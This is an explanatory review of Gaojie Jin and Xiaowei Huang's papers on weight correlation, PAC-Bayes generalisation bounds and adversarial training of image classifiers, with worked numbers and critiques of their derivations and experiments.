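# Gaojie Jin and Xiaowei Huang on weight statistics, generalisation and adversarial training

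## What problem do the papers address, and what must a reader know first?

Gaojie Jin and Xiaowei Huang are computer scientists who work on making neural networks reliable. A neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right output on a collection of examples. Between 2020 and 2023, Jin, Huang and their co-authors published three papers that treat the weights as random variables instead of fixed numbers, and use their statistics to train networks that make fewer mistakes on new inputs.

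Jin did most of this work as a doctoral student at the University of Liverpool, under Huang and Xinping Yi, and finished with a thesis called *Reliable Deep Neural Networks with Randomised Weights* (2023). Huang came to the subject from formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. Huang's staff page describes DLV, a tool from 2017, as one of the first verification algorithms for deep networks. Yi is an author of every paper in the series, and Sven Schewe, another Liverpool computer scientist, is an author of all but the 2023 paper.

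The first paper in the series, *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020), linked the similarity between neurons' weights to a network's performance on new data. The next two papers, both at the computer vision conference CVPR, studied networks under attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) penalised correlation among the weights while training the network to resist manipulated inputs. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) added small random noise to the weights during the same kind of training. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which the journal IEEE TPAMI accepted in June 2025, extends the 2022 paper with a tighter theoretical bound and experiments on more architectures, including vision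 transformers.

### The generalisation gap and a bound on it

A network's generalisation gap is its loss on new data minus its loss on the training data, where "loss" is whatever measure of error the researcher has chosen. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 12% of new ones has a gap of 11 percentage points. The 2020 paper calls this gap the generalisation error. Researchers can't compute the loss on all future data, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training. CIFAR-10, the image collection used for most of the numbers below, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels and in one of ten classes.

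A test set can measure the generalisation gap after training, but it doesn't show how to shrink it. Theorists want an upper limit on the gap that depends only on the training data and the network, because people could then see which quantities raise the limit and reduce them. The PAC-Bayes framework, which goes back to David McAllester in the late 1990s, provides such limits.

It works with distributions over weights. The prior, P, is a distribution that the researcher fixes before seeing any data, typically a cloud of Gaussian noise around the starting weights. The posterior, Q, is a distribution chosen after training, typically a similar cloud around the trained weights. (Despite the name, Q need not come from Bayes' rule.) The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from P: it is zero when the two coincide and grows as training pulls them apart. In the form that Jin and colleagues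 use in 2020, the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples:

average loss on new data ≤ average loss on training data + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

Both averages are taken over networks drawn from Q. KL roughly measures how much the weights have absorbed from the training set. A network whose weights have moved far from the prior may have memorised its examples, and the theorem's bound grows with that distance. With more training data, the same distance adds less to the bound.

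With m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and KL = 1,000, log(m/δ) is about 13.8, the fraction is 1,013.8 / 99,998, and its square root is about 0.10. If the loss is the share of misclassified images, the error on new images exceeds the training error by at most about ten percentage points, which is a useful guarantee. At KL = 10,000 the margin is 32 points. It passes 100 points just below KL = 100,000, about twice the number of training examples, and the bound then gives no information because no error rate can exceed 100%.

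Real networks reach that point easily. If P and Q are Gaussian distributions with the same independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights. If training moves them by a typical 0.135σ each, KL is already 100,000. A larger σ shrinks KL, but the noisy networks drawn from Q then misclassify more training images, which raises the first term of the bound. Both can stay small if the network tolerates a lot of noise in its weights without losing accuracy. Researchers say that such a network sits in a "flat" region of the loss landscape.

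The two papers on the 2022 method start from a variant by Neyshabur and co-authors that covers the trained network itself, not just an average over noisy copies. It needs a margin γ. A training image counts as correct only if the right class beats every other by more than γ, and the noise must shift the network's outputs by less than γ/4 at least half the time. The added term is also larger, at 4√( (KL + log(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ). The same KL of 1,000 now adds 57 percentage points instead of ten, and the bound becomes uninformative at a KL of about 3,100. Neither form can therefore be expected to certify the error rate of a large network. They can suggest what to reduce during training, but even that is uncertain, because lowering a bound on the error does not by itself lower the error.

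The KL formula just given, distance over 2σ², requires the noise on each weight to be independent of the noise on every other. Earlier work assumed this because KL between general distributions is very hard to estimate in millions of dimensions. Jin and colleagues point out in 2020 that the off-the-shelf estimators, which go dimension by dimension and ignore correlations, can be arbitrarily wrong. Even Gaussians are unwieldy, because a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, and their full covariance matrix has a trillion entries. Assuming independence replaces that matrix with a single number, σ.

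Assuming that weights are independent is harmless for the prior, because programmers initialise them independently. The assumption is hard to believe after training, since every weight has been responding to the same data and errors. Jin and colleagues called it "common (but unrealistic)" in 2022. Dropping it adds a term to the KL divergence that depends on the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix and grows as the weights become more correlated. The 2020 and 2022 papers use this term.

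The group came to statistical bounds from verification. Exact verification can prove, for one image, that no change within a given limit alters the network's answer. But the problem is NP-hard, and according to Huang's page at the University of Liverpool, the approach does not scale to production networks. A PAC-Bayes bound covers the whole distribution of inputs at once, but it holds only on average and with high probability. In the conclusion of the 2020 paper, Jin and colleagues liken generalisation error to software failure. They ask whether verification could improve on PAC-Bayes bounds, and whether measures of network complexity and training penalties could help towards deep learning systems that are "correct by construction".

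The analogy is natural for a safety researcher, because a deployed system will meet inputs that no engineer tried, and the gap is the part of its failure rate that doesn't show up in training. But the 2020 paper leaves the link to verification as future work, and the group has since turned to other statistical guarantees, such as conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Huang's page describes the PAC-Bayes bounds as "still loose for large models" and this later turn as "the practical sweet spot".

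### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

So far "new data" has meant more images of the same kind, but an attacker can also alter images to make a network misclassify them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network that read 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. When they shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the network's loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%. An input altered in this way, so that it is very close to a real one but misclassified, is called an adversarial example.

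A claim that a network resists attack must state how much the attacker may change the input. For colour images such as those in CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each of a pixel's three colour values by at most 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. A change that small is hard to see, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with no attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack within the limit.

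Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights: the average over training examples of ( the maximum, over allowed changes to the input, of the loss )

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it. PGD starts at or near the original image, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves any colour value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. The standard recipe, which Jin and colleagues follow in 2023, takes ten steps of 2/255. Training then adjusts the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary ones. Each of the ten steps needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training takes around eleven times as much gradient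 computation as normal training.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) constructed a toy case in which inputs lie on a line cut into stripes with alternating labels. Each stripe is as wide as the attacker's reach. A classifier that learns the stripes perfectly makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every attacked one, because a different stripe is always within reach. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The paper splits robust error into natural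 error, which is ordinary mistakes, and boundary error, which comes from inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the largest disagreement that an attack can cause between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images, multiplied by a weight 1/λ. A larger 1/λ makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Jin and colleagues build their 2023 method on TRADES and set 1/λ to 6, a common choice.

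The generalisation gap is much larger under attack. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (NeurIPS 2020), Wu, Xia and Wang trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Its final robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points, compared with under ten for ordinary training. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103, after which the network kept improving on the attacked training images and the gap widened.

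Several things seem to contribute. A robust classifier has to classify every input in a box around each image correctly, and separating boxes takes a more complicated boundary than separating points. A more complicated boundary requires more capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD failed to learn and assigned every image to one class. Robust classification also requires more data, according to theoretical work that Wu and colleagues cite. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are plenty for ordinary classification but apparently too few for robust classification.

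Wu and colleagues noticed that the gap widened as the loss landscape around the weights grew sharper, and they designed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to flatten it. In each round, AWP first attacks the images, then shifts the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch. The shift is a small fraction of the size of each layer's weights (1% in their main comparison). AWP computes the training update at the shifted weights, applies it, and removes the shift. Wu and colleagues justify the method with a PAC-Bayes bound in which one term is the average rise in loss under random noise on the weights. AWP tries to reduce the worst-case rise instead. Of the methods they compared, stopping training early gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap but not the best test robustness, because a network that stops early has learned less robustness to carry over to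 test data.

### Measuring robustness

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the network. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so it overestimates robust accuracy by an unknown amount. The common test that needs little compute is PGD-20, which is the procedure above with 20 steps.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two ways in which PGD fails. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves it stuck. It also usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is extremely confident, so a defence that only inflates confidence can make the attack fail without making any image safer. Over 43 models, the strongest standard version of PGD with that loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Croce and Hein's version, with an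 automatic step size and a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs, lowered it to 48.53%, so about six points of the apparent robustness came from the choice of attack.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two of these improved PGD attacks with two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB also uses gradients, but Square Attack only queries the network, so vanished gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to make the network misclassify it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models it was more than ten points lower. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. If a gain in robust accuracy appears under PGD-20 but disappears under AutoAttack, it most likely holds only against PGD.

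## Do networks with less correlated weights generalise better?

The 2020 paper studies generalisation to ordinary test images, with no attacker. Jin and colleagues took their idea from neuroscience, where correlation between neurons affects how a brain encodes information. They proposed that an artificial network will have a larger generalisation gap when its neurons have more similar weights.

### Measuring weight correlation

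A neuron in a fully connected layer has one weight for each output of the previous layer, and these weights form a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The weight correlation of a layer, ρ, is the average absolute cosine similarity between the weight vectors of all pairs of neurons in that layer. Because of the absolute value, two neurons whose weight vectors point in opposite directions count as fully correlated.

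Convolutional layers instead use filters, which have a small grid of weights, usually 3 by 3, for each input channel. Jin and colleagues compare two filters one channel at a time, taking the absolute cosine similarity of the two grids, and then average over channels and pairs of filters. One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *How does Weight Correlation Affect Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) asked why they did not compare whole filters.

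The choice matters because vectors with few entries resemble each other more by chance. Two random directions in nine dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.273, while in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the average is about 0.014. A network of 3 by 3 filters therefore has a weight correlation of about 0.27 before training.

For the paper's first evidence, Jin and colleagues trained two small fully connected networks, one with four layers of 30 neurons and one with a layer of 110 followed by a layer of 10. Average weight correlation rose during training from 0.152 to 0.175 in the narrow network and from 0.074 to 0.119 in the wide one, and the narrow network had the larger generalisation gap. But random vectors with 30 and 110 entries have average similarities of about 0.15 and 0.08, so much of the difference in correlation may come from the networks'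 widths. A reviewer pointed out that width or depth could also explain the difference in generalisation. Another noted that training error fell steadily in both networks while the gap and the weight correlation rose, so one could equally call training error a good predictor of the gap.

### From weight correlation to the bound

The PAC-Bayes bound grows with KL(Q‖P), the divergence between the distributions over weights after training (the posterior, Q) and before it (the prior, P). Jin and colleagues keep the usual prior, with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on every weight. They centre the posterior on the trained weights and give it the same variance, but let the noise on different neurons' weights be correlated.

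In a layer of N neurons with M inputs each, every input has N weights, one per neuron. Jin and colleagues assume that the noise on any two of these N weights has correlation ρ, which they set to the layer's weight correlation. They treat noise on weights attached to different inputs as independent.

The formula for KL between two Gaussians includes half the logarithm of det Σ_P / det Σ_Q, the ratio of the determinants of their covariance matrices. A determinant measures the volume that the noise fills, and correlation squashes that volume. For N variables that all have correlation ρ with each other, the correlation matrix has the eigenvalue 1 − ρ repeated N − 1 times and the eigenvalue 1 + (N − 1)ρ once. Its determinant is the product of these. The layer has one such matrix for each of its M inputs, so the logarithm of the ratio is:

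g = −(N − 1)M ln(1 − ρ) − M ln(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

g is zero at ρ = 0, rises with ρ, and goes to infinity as ρ approaches 1. For a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each, g is about 3,189 at ρ = 0.3 and 1,906 at ρ = 0.2.

The printed lemma adds the whole of g to the KL divergence, although the general formula a few lines earlier halves the log-determinant. The correct contributions are therefore about 1,594 and 953. With 50,000 training examples and no other contribution to KL, they would allow gaps of 12.7 and 9.8 percentage points. The slip doesn't affect the direction of the result, and in training it only rescales the penalty. But it doubles the influence of g relative to the distance the weights have moved, which could matter when the sum is used to compare networks.

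### Does the bound support the idea?

Jin and colleagues conclude that reducing weight correlation tightens the bound and so improves generalisation. But PAC-Bayes holds for any posterior Q the analyst chooses. Another analyst could put independent noise on the same trained network's weights and get g = 0, however similar its neurons are. In the example above, this would reduce the allowed gap from 12.7 points to 1.2. With the means and variances fixed, independence gives the smallest possible KL, so the KL term in the 2020 bound is never smaller than the one it replaces, although Jin and colleagues present their result as a way to estimate the gap more tightly.

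Correlated noise could still give a better bound overall. The bound also includes the average training loss of the noisy networks, and noise that follows the flat directions of the loss landscape may raise that loss less than independent noise of the same size. To make that case, Jin and colleagues would have had to measure the training loss under their posterior, but they worked out only the KL term.

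They also measure a different quantity from the one in the formula. Weight correlation compares the trained weight vectors, which are the centre of the posterior, whereas the determinant depends on the random noise around that centre. Two neurons can have identical trained weights and independent noise, or very different weights and strongly correlated noise.

In an appendix, Jin and colleagues define the covariance as the expected product of the weights, without subtracting their means. They therefore treat the similarity of the trained vectors as correlation in the noise. They acknowledge "a gap between our hypothetical covariance and true covariance", but say that estimating the true covariance from samples also has problems, and they leave the question open.

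The reviewers had similar doubts. One wrote that the posterior "essentially comes from nowhere" and has no reason to match the one that the training method produces. After reading the rebuttal, this reviewer added that PAC-Bayes "can justify anything". Another observed that building any training penalty into the prior can yield a bound containing that penalty. These objections don't rule out that the penalty works, but they mean that the case for weight correlation rests on the experiments, where NeurIPS's meta-review also found "clear evidence" for the method.

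### Ranking nine networks

Jin and colleagues trained nine networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether a score computed from the weights could rank them by generalisation gap. Their combined score adds g to the usual distance term, the squared distance the weights moved during training divided by 2σ². In the table, FCN means fully connected network. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are standard families of convolutional image classifiers, and the numbers after their names are their depths in layers. The gap is in units of loss.

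| Network | Weight correlation | Combined score | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN1 | 0.297 | 114,000 | 2.056 |
| FCN2 | 0.296 | 124,000 | 2.354 |
| VGG11 | 0.273 | 34,100 | 0.929 |
| VGG16 | 0.275 | 37,300 | 0.553 |
| VGG19 | 0.274 | 42,600 | 0.678 |
| ResNet18 | 0.732 | 134,000 | 2.681 |
| ResNet34 | 0.733 | 130,000 | 2.552 |
| ResNet50 | 0.278 | 16.2 million | 2.807 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.357 | 1.04 billion | 1.437 |

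Nine networks make 36 pairs. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs a score ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, divided by 36. The combined score ranked 29 pairs correctly, for a τ of 0.61. The best competing score, which multiplies the number of weights by a measure of how far training moved them, ranked 26 correctly, only three fewer, for a τ of 0.44. Weight correlation alone and the distance term alone each reached 0.33.

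On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the combined score reached 0.55, weight correlation alone 0.44 and the distance term alone 0.33. The measure that came second on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.27. The combined score came first both times, which is encouraging, but both tests used the same nine architectures.

Weight correlation is poor at ranking networks within a family. Seven of the 36 pairs compare two networks of the same family, and on CIFAR-10 weight correlation puts all seven in the wrong order. The pairs it orders correctly there are all from different families, such as a VGG and a ResNet, which differ in many other ways. On CIFAR-100 it orders four of the seven correctly. The combined score orders five of the seven correctly on CIFAR-10.

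The values for the VGG networks, 0.273 to 0.275, are almost exactly what random 3 by 3 filters would give. For these networks, g seems to depend on layer sizes and hardly at all on what training did to the filters. But neurons in the fully connected networks have at least 1,000 inputs each, so chance would give them a weight correlation below 0.03, and theirs is about ten times that. ResNet50 is close to the chance level for 3 by 3 filters and has the largest gap. Size cannot fully explain the combined score's success, since the number of weights alone had a τ of only 0.22.

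Jin and colleagues had to adjust the score to make it usable. The first layer of FCN1 has 5,000 neurons with 3,072 inputs each, and at ρ = 0.3 its g would be about 5.5 million, far too large for the bound to be informative. They capped g at 50,000 per layer and divided the total by the number of layers. A layer of 512 filters with 512 input channels reaches that cap at a correlation of about 0.18, and further correlation doesn't change the score. The published scores don't quite fit this description, because g contributes more than 100,000 to the score of FCN1, and an average of terms capped at 50,000 cannot exceed 50,000.

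### Training with a penalty on weight correlation

Weight correlation descent (WCD) adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to g summed over the layers and multiplied by α, which controls the penalty's strength. At each update, the gradient of g turns similar weight vectors away from each other, more strongly when the layer's correlation is high.

Jin and colleagues tested the penalty on very narrow networks because it involves every pair of neurons in a layer, which requires a lot of computation. Their versions of VGG, marked with an asterisk, have four or eight filters per layer, compared with 64 to 512 in the standard versions. FCN3 is a fully connected network whose ten hidden layers shrink from 52 neurons to 16. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothes, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers. The table gives the percentage of test images that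 each network misclassified, first without WCD and then with it.

| Network | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN3 | 12.7 → 12.1 | 4.1 → 3.5 | 50.7 → 50.2 | 20.5 → 20.5 |
| VGG11* | 13.1 → 12.3 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 42.8 → 42.2 | 29.0 → 28.7 |
| VGG16* | 13.0 → 12.4 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 39.0 → 37.7 | 20.3 → 19.6 |
| VGG19* | 11.6 → 11.4 | 1.6 → 1.6 | 40.5 → 38.8 | 19.5 → 19.1 |

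The penalty lowers weight correlation. In the VGG networks, the correlation fell from 0.35–0.50 to 0.16–0.31, which is around or below chance. Error fell in 13 of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in two and rose in one, but most of the changes are small. Jin and colleagues give every error rate a margin of ±0.5 points, and only the CIFAR-10 results for VGG16* and VGG19* differ by more than one point, so that the margins don't overlap.

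The procedure also allowed luck to affect the results. Jin and colleagues trained some models several times so that they could compare networks at the same training loss, and then reported the best loss from the final epochs. A reviewer objected to picking the best epoch because this can amount to tuning on the test set, and recommended choosing the epoch on separate validation data.

An appendix adds two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, WCD lowered the error rate of VGG11* from 76.3% to 75.0% but raised that of VGG16* from 75.5% to 76.0%. On Caltech-256, it lowered the error rate of VGG16* from 91.1% to 88.9% and that of VGG19* from 90.9% to 88.6%. Results from networks that misclassify nine images in ten are weak evidence about the networks people use. Even on CIFAR-10, the WCD networks have error rates of 38% or more, while the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate below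 5%.

Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues had already run a similar test on larger networks in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016), where they penalised the cosine similarity between neurons' weight vectors. The 2020 paper doesn't cite this work, and its reviewers treated the idea as new. The penalty, called OrthoReg, reduced the error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 6.55% to 6.29%. It reduced the error of a small convolutional network on MNIST from 0.92% to 0.75%, but only from 0.70% to 0.66% when the network already used dropout. Penalising similar weights therefore seems to help a little in realistic networks too, and less when other techniques have already reduced the redundancy.

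Rodríguez and colleagues also compared a penalty on all correlated pairs with one that ignores negatively correlated pairs. Both beat ordinary training on MNIST, and the second did better. They concluded that negatively correlated neurons are useful. WCD uses absolute values, so it penalises negatively correlated neurons as heavily as positively correlated ones.

### Weight expansion and dropout

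The group continued to use weight correlation after 2020. In *Neuronal Correlation*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2022) studied correlation between the outputs of neurons and used weight correlation to estimate it with little computation. In one comparison, the generalisation gap grew as neuronal correlation rose from about 0.22 to 0.4. They did not claim a direct link between the two, because the causal relation was unclear.

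A second follow-up, *Weight Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022), moved from the trained weights to the noise around them. It defines the "weight volume" of a layer as the determinant of the correlation matrix of its random weights, which is 1 when the weights are uncorrelated and 0 when some weights completely determine others. Its KL formula includes the factor of one half that was missing earlier. An appendix splits the weights into a trained part and a random part with mean zero, a distinction the 2020 derivation blurred, and explains that weight volume depends only on the random part.

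They use weight volume to explain dropout, a common technique that switches off each neuron with probability q at every training step and scales up the rest. Under their assumptions, this independent switching raises the variance of each neuron's weight updates but leaves the covariance between two neurons' updates unchanged. The correlation between the updates therefore falls to at most 1 − q times its value without dropout. The proof covers only a single training step, because they found the whole of training too complicated to analyse.

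Jin and colleagues estimated weight volume from samples, which they collected by repeatedly adding noise to a trained network, training it for one more epoch at a low learning rate, and keeping the result if its loss had barely changed. They also estimated it from the curvature of the loss. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, dropout raised the sampling estimate from 0.05 to 0.12 and the curvature estimate from 0.05 to 0.14, while the generalisation gap fell from 0.87 to 0.30.

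They then trained 864 networks, up from nine in 2020, and measured how much information various scores carried about the gap. Scores that included weight volume carried more than the others in most comparisons, and about three times as much as the best of the others in one comparison among VGG networks on CIFAR-10. However, the networks were trained with dropout rates of 0, 0.15 or 0.3, and the scores that included weight volume tracked the dropout rate far more closely than the others did. Much of their advantage may come from tracking dropout, which reduces the gap whatever the mechanism.

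The authors therefore looked for ways to change weight volume without dropout. Noise designed to expand it lowered test loss in VGG16 and AlexNet, an older image classifier, and noise that contracted it raised test loss. This is better evidence than a correlation across networks, because the authors intervened on the volume. But the contracting noise may also have harmed the networks in other ways, and the authors kept only the runs in which the volume had shrunk. A large weight volume also doesn't seem necessary for good generalisation. Weight decay and batch normalisation are also standard ways to improve generalisation, but they hardly changed the volume in the authors' experiment.

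## Does reducing weight correlation make adversarial training work better?

In 2022, Jin and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial training, where the generalisation gap is much larger and an effective penalty could help more. They also redefined weight correlation as a matrix, R, for each layer, whose entries are the correlations between the random noise on each pair of individual weights. This removes a mismatch in the 2020 paper, where the formula used noise but the measurement used trained weights. But noise correlations are hard to estimate, because a trained network has only one value for each weight.

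### A bound with correlated noise

Jin and colleagues start from the margin form of the PAC-Bayes bound. They keep the usual prior but let the posterior's noise be correlated within each layer, with correlation matrix R.

This adds −ln det R to the KL divergence for each layer. (The exact term is half of that, the same slip as in 2020, but this bound holds only up to constant factors.) Correlation also limits how large σ can be, because the margin bound limits how far the noise may shift the network's outputs, and correlated noise can add up in one direction and shift them more. A smaller σ then raises the distance term in the KL divergence. The bound accounts for this with the spectral norms (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) of two matrices derived from R, one for the rows of the layer's noise matrix and one for its columns.

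A layer of two neurons with a single shared input has only two weights, so R is a 2-by-2 matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue is the spectral norm for the rows. The last column gives the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squares of all the entries), which the training penalty will use.

| Correlation between the two weights | det R | −ln det R | Largest eigenvalue | Squared Frobenius norm |
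|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 2.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 2.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every term is smallest when R is the identity matrix, that is, when the noise is uncorrelated. Jin and colleagues conclude that training should push R towards the identity.

However, as in 2020, the analyst can set R to the identity for any trained network. This time correlated noise can't offset its penalty through a lower training loss, because the training term in the margin bound uses the trained network itself and doesn't depend on R. So the "improved" bound is never lower than the independent-noise bound it generalises. In principle, correlated noise could still help by following directions that barely change the outputs, which would allow a larger σ. But the derivation bounds the change in outputs using only spectral norms, so it can't capture this benefit.

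The two versions of the work treat the attack differently. The 2022 paper builds on a 2019 bound by Farzan Farnia, Jesse Zhang and David Tse, which multiplies the main complexity term by (1 + C)². For a one-step attack of size ε,

C = (ε/κ) × (product of all layers' spectral norms) × (sum over layers of the product of spectral norms up to that layer)

κ is a lower bound on the size of the loss gradient over all inputs. For a five-layer network with ε/κ = 0.1 and a spectral norm of 2 in each layer, C is about 198 and the complexity term grows roughly 40,000-fold. A confident network has gradients close to zero on some inputs, which makes κ very small and C even larger.

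The journal version instead builds on *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023), whose bound has no such factor. Xiao, Sun and Luo show that a change in the weights can alter the margin on an input by at most an amount proportional to the input's length. The same limit holds for the worst margin within distance ε of the input, with ε added to the length. The attack therefore only changes B² to (B + ε)² in the bound, where B is the greatest length an input can have.

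For CIFAR-10 images with colour values between 0 and 1, B is at most 55.4, and a change of 8/255 to every value has length 1.74, so the factor grows by about 6%. This is far tighter, but a 6% increase under a square root can't explain why the gap is so much larger under attack than in ordinary training. The difference would have to come from the size of the trained weights and the margins on the training images. The terms in R and the penalty are essentially the same in both versions.

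### From the bound to the penalty

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons has 262,144 weights, so its R has about 69 billion entries. Computing the determinant of R at every training step is infeasible, so Jin and colleagues use a series of approximations to get a usable penalty.

They first replace the determinant and the spectral norms with the squared Frobenius norm. In the two-weight example, all three measures improve together. They prove the same for larger matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all equal, and it holds approximately in simulations with 10,000 random matrices of 9 and of 16 dimensions. The relationship can fail when the correlations differ in sign. Three weights with pairwise correlations of 0.4 give a determinant of 0.648 and a largest eigenvalue of 1.8. If all three correlations are −0.4, the Frobenius norm is the same, but the determinant falls to 0.392, which is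 worse for the bound, and the largest eigenvalue falls to 1.4, which is better.

Next they estimate R with the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the weights vary more in directions where the loss is flatter. The approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, but they use it in the penalty throughout training.

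The Hessian of a layer is as large as R. An existing method approximates it as a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix out of two small ones. One contains the average product of each pair of activations entering the layer (their second-moment matrix), and the other contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the activation function. For the 512-by-512 layer, this reduces 69 billion entries to about half a million.

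The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so the approximate R also has two factors, and its squared Frobenius norm is the product of theirs. S2O penalises only the factor that comes from the activations. For both clean and attacked images, it inverts the activations' second-moment matrix, rescales the result to have ones on the diagonal, and adds its squared Frobenius norm, multiplied by a strength α, to the training loss. Reducing this factor's norm reduces the norm of the estimated R only if the other factor's norm doesn't grow enough to cancel the reduction.

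In the journal version, Jin and colleagues save time by computing the penalty on the last layer alone, although the bound adds up terms from every layer. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the last layer has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. An appendix to the 2022 paper describes a further shortcut, in which the code directly penalises pairs of highly correlated activations.

In practice, S2O trains a network whose activations are less redundant. The theorem is about correlations in hypothetical noise on the weights, and it takes four approximations to get from those correlations to the activations. One could justify the same penalty without PAC-Bayes, because redundant features waste capacity.

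Jin and colleagues checked whether the penalty changes R. For some of the weights of a ResNet-18, S2O raised the determinant and lowered the spectral norms, according to both the Laplace estimate and a sampling estimate. The Laplace estimate contains the quantity that the penalty reduces, so its improvement is weak evidence. The sampling estimate, which works much as in *Weight Expansion*, is better evidence. But it uses only 50 sets of weights, so the determinant is always zero for more than 50 weights, and the method can examine only a tiny part of the network at a time. It also can't show that the lower correlation made the network more robust.

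### The 2022 results

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. With α = 0.1, S2O raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.77% to 55.11% and under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 48.3%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.41% to 83.65%. An epoch took 368 seconds instead of 309, about 20% longer. On CIFAR-100, PGD-20 accuracy rose from 28.02% to 30.58%, and on SVHN it rose from 60.91% to 64.83%.

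Jin and colleagues then varied the strength of the penalty. The gap here is PGD-20 accuracy on training images minus PGD-20 accuracy on test images.

| α | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD-20, training images | PGD-20, test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41 | 47.1 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 48.5 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 48.3 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 |
| 0.2 | 83.43 | 47.8 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 |
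| 0.3 | 82.89 | 46.5 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 46.7 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 |

The gap between training and test accuracy narrows as the theory would suggest, but that doesn't necessarily make the network more robust. At α = 0.3, the gap is 4.4 points smaller than without the penalty, and about 3 of those points come from lower accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on test images is 1.5 points above the baseline under PGD-20 but 0.6 points below it under AutoAttack, which is a stricter test. Most of the other experiments use α = 0.3 by default.

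Even the baseline gap of 9.56 points is much smaller than the 41 points that Wu and colleagues measured for a similar network after 200 epochs. The baseline's 62% accuracy on attacked training images suggests that these figures come from much earlier in training. Jin and colleagues report on their code page that one of their S2O networks performed best between epochs 100 and 110. The results therefore seem to show what S2O adds to early stopping, and they don't establish whether it prevents the later decline.

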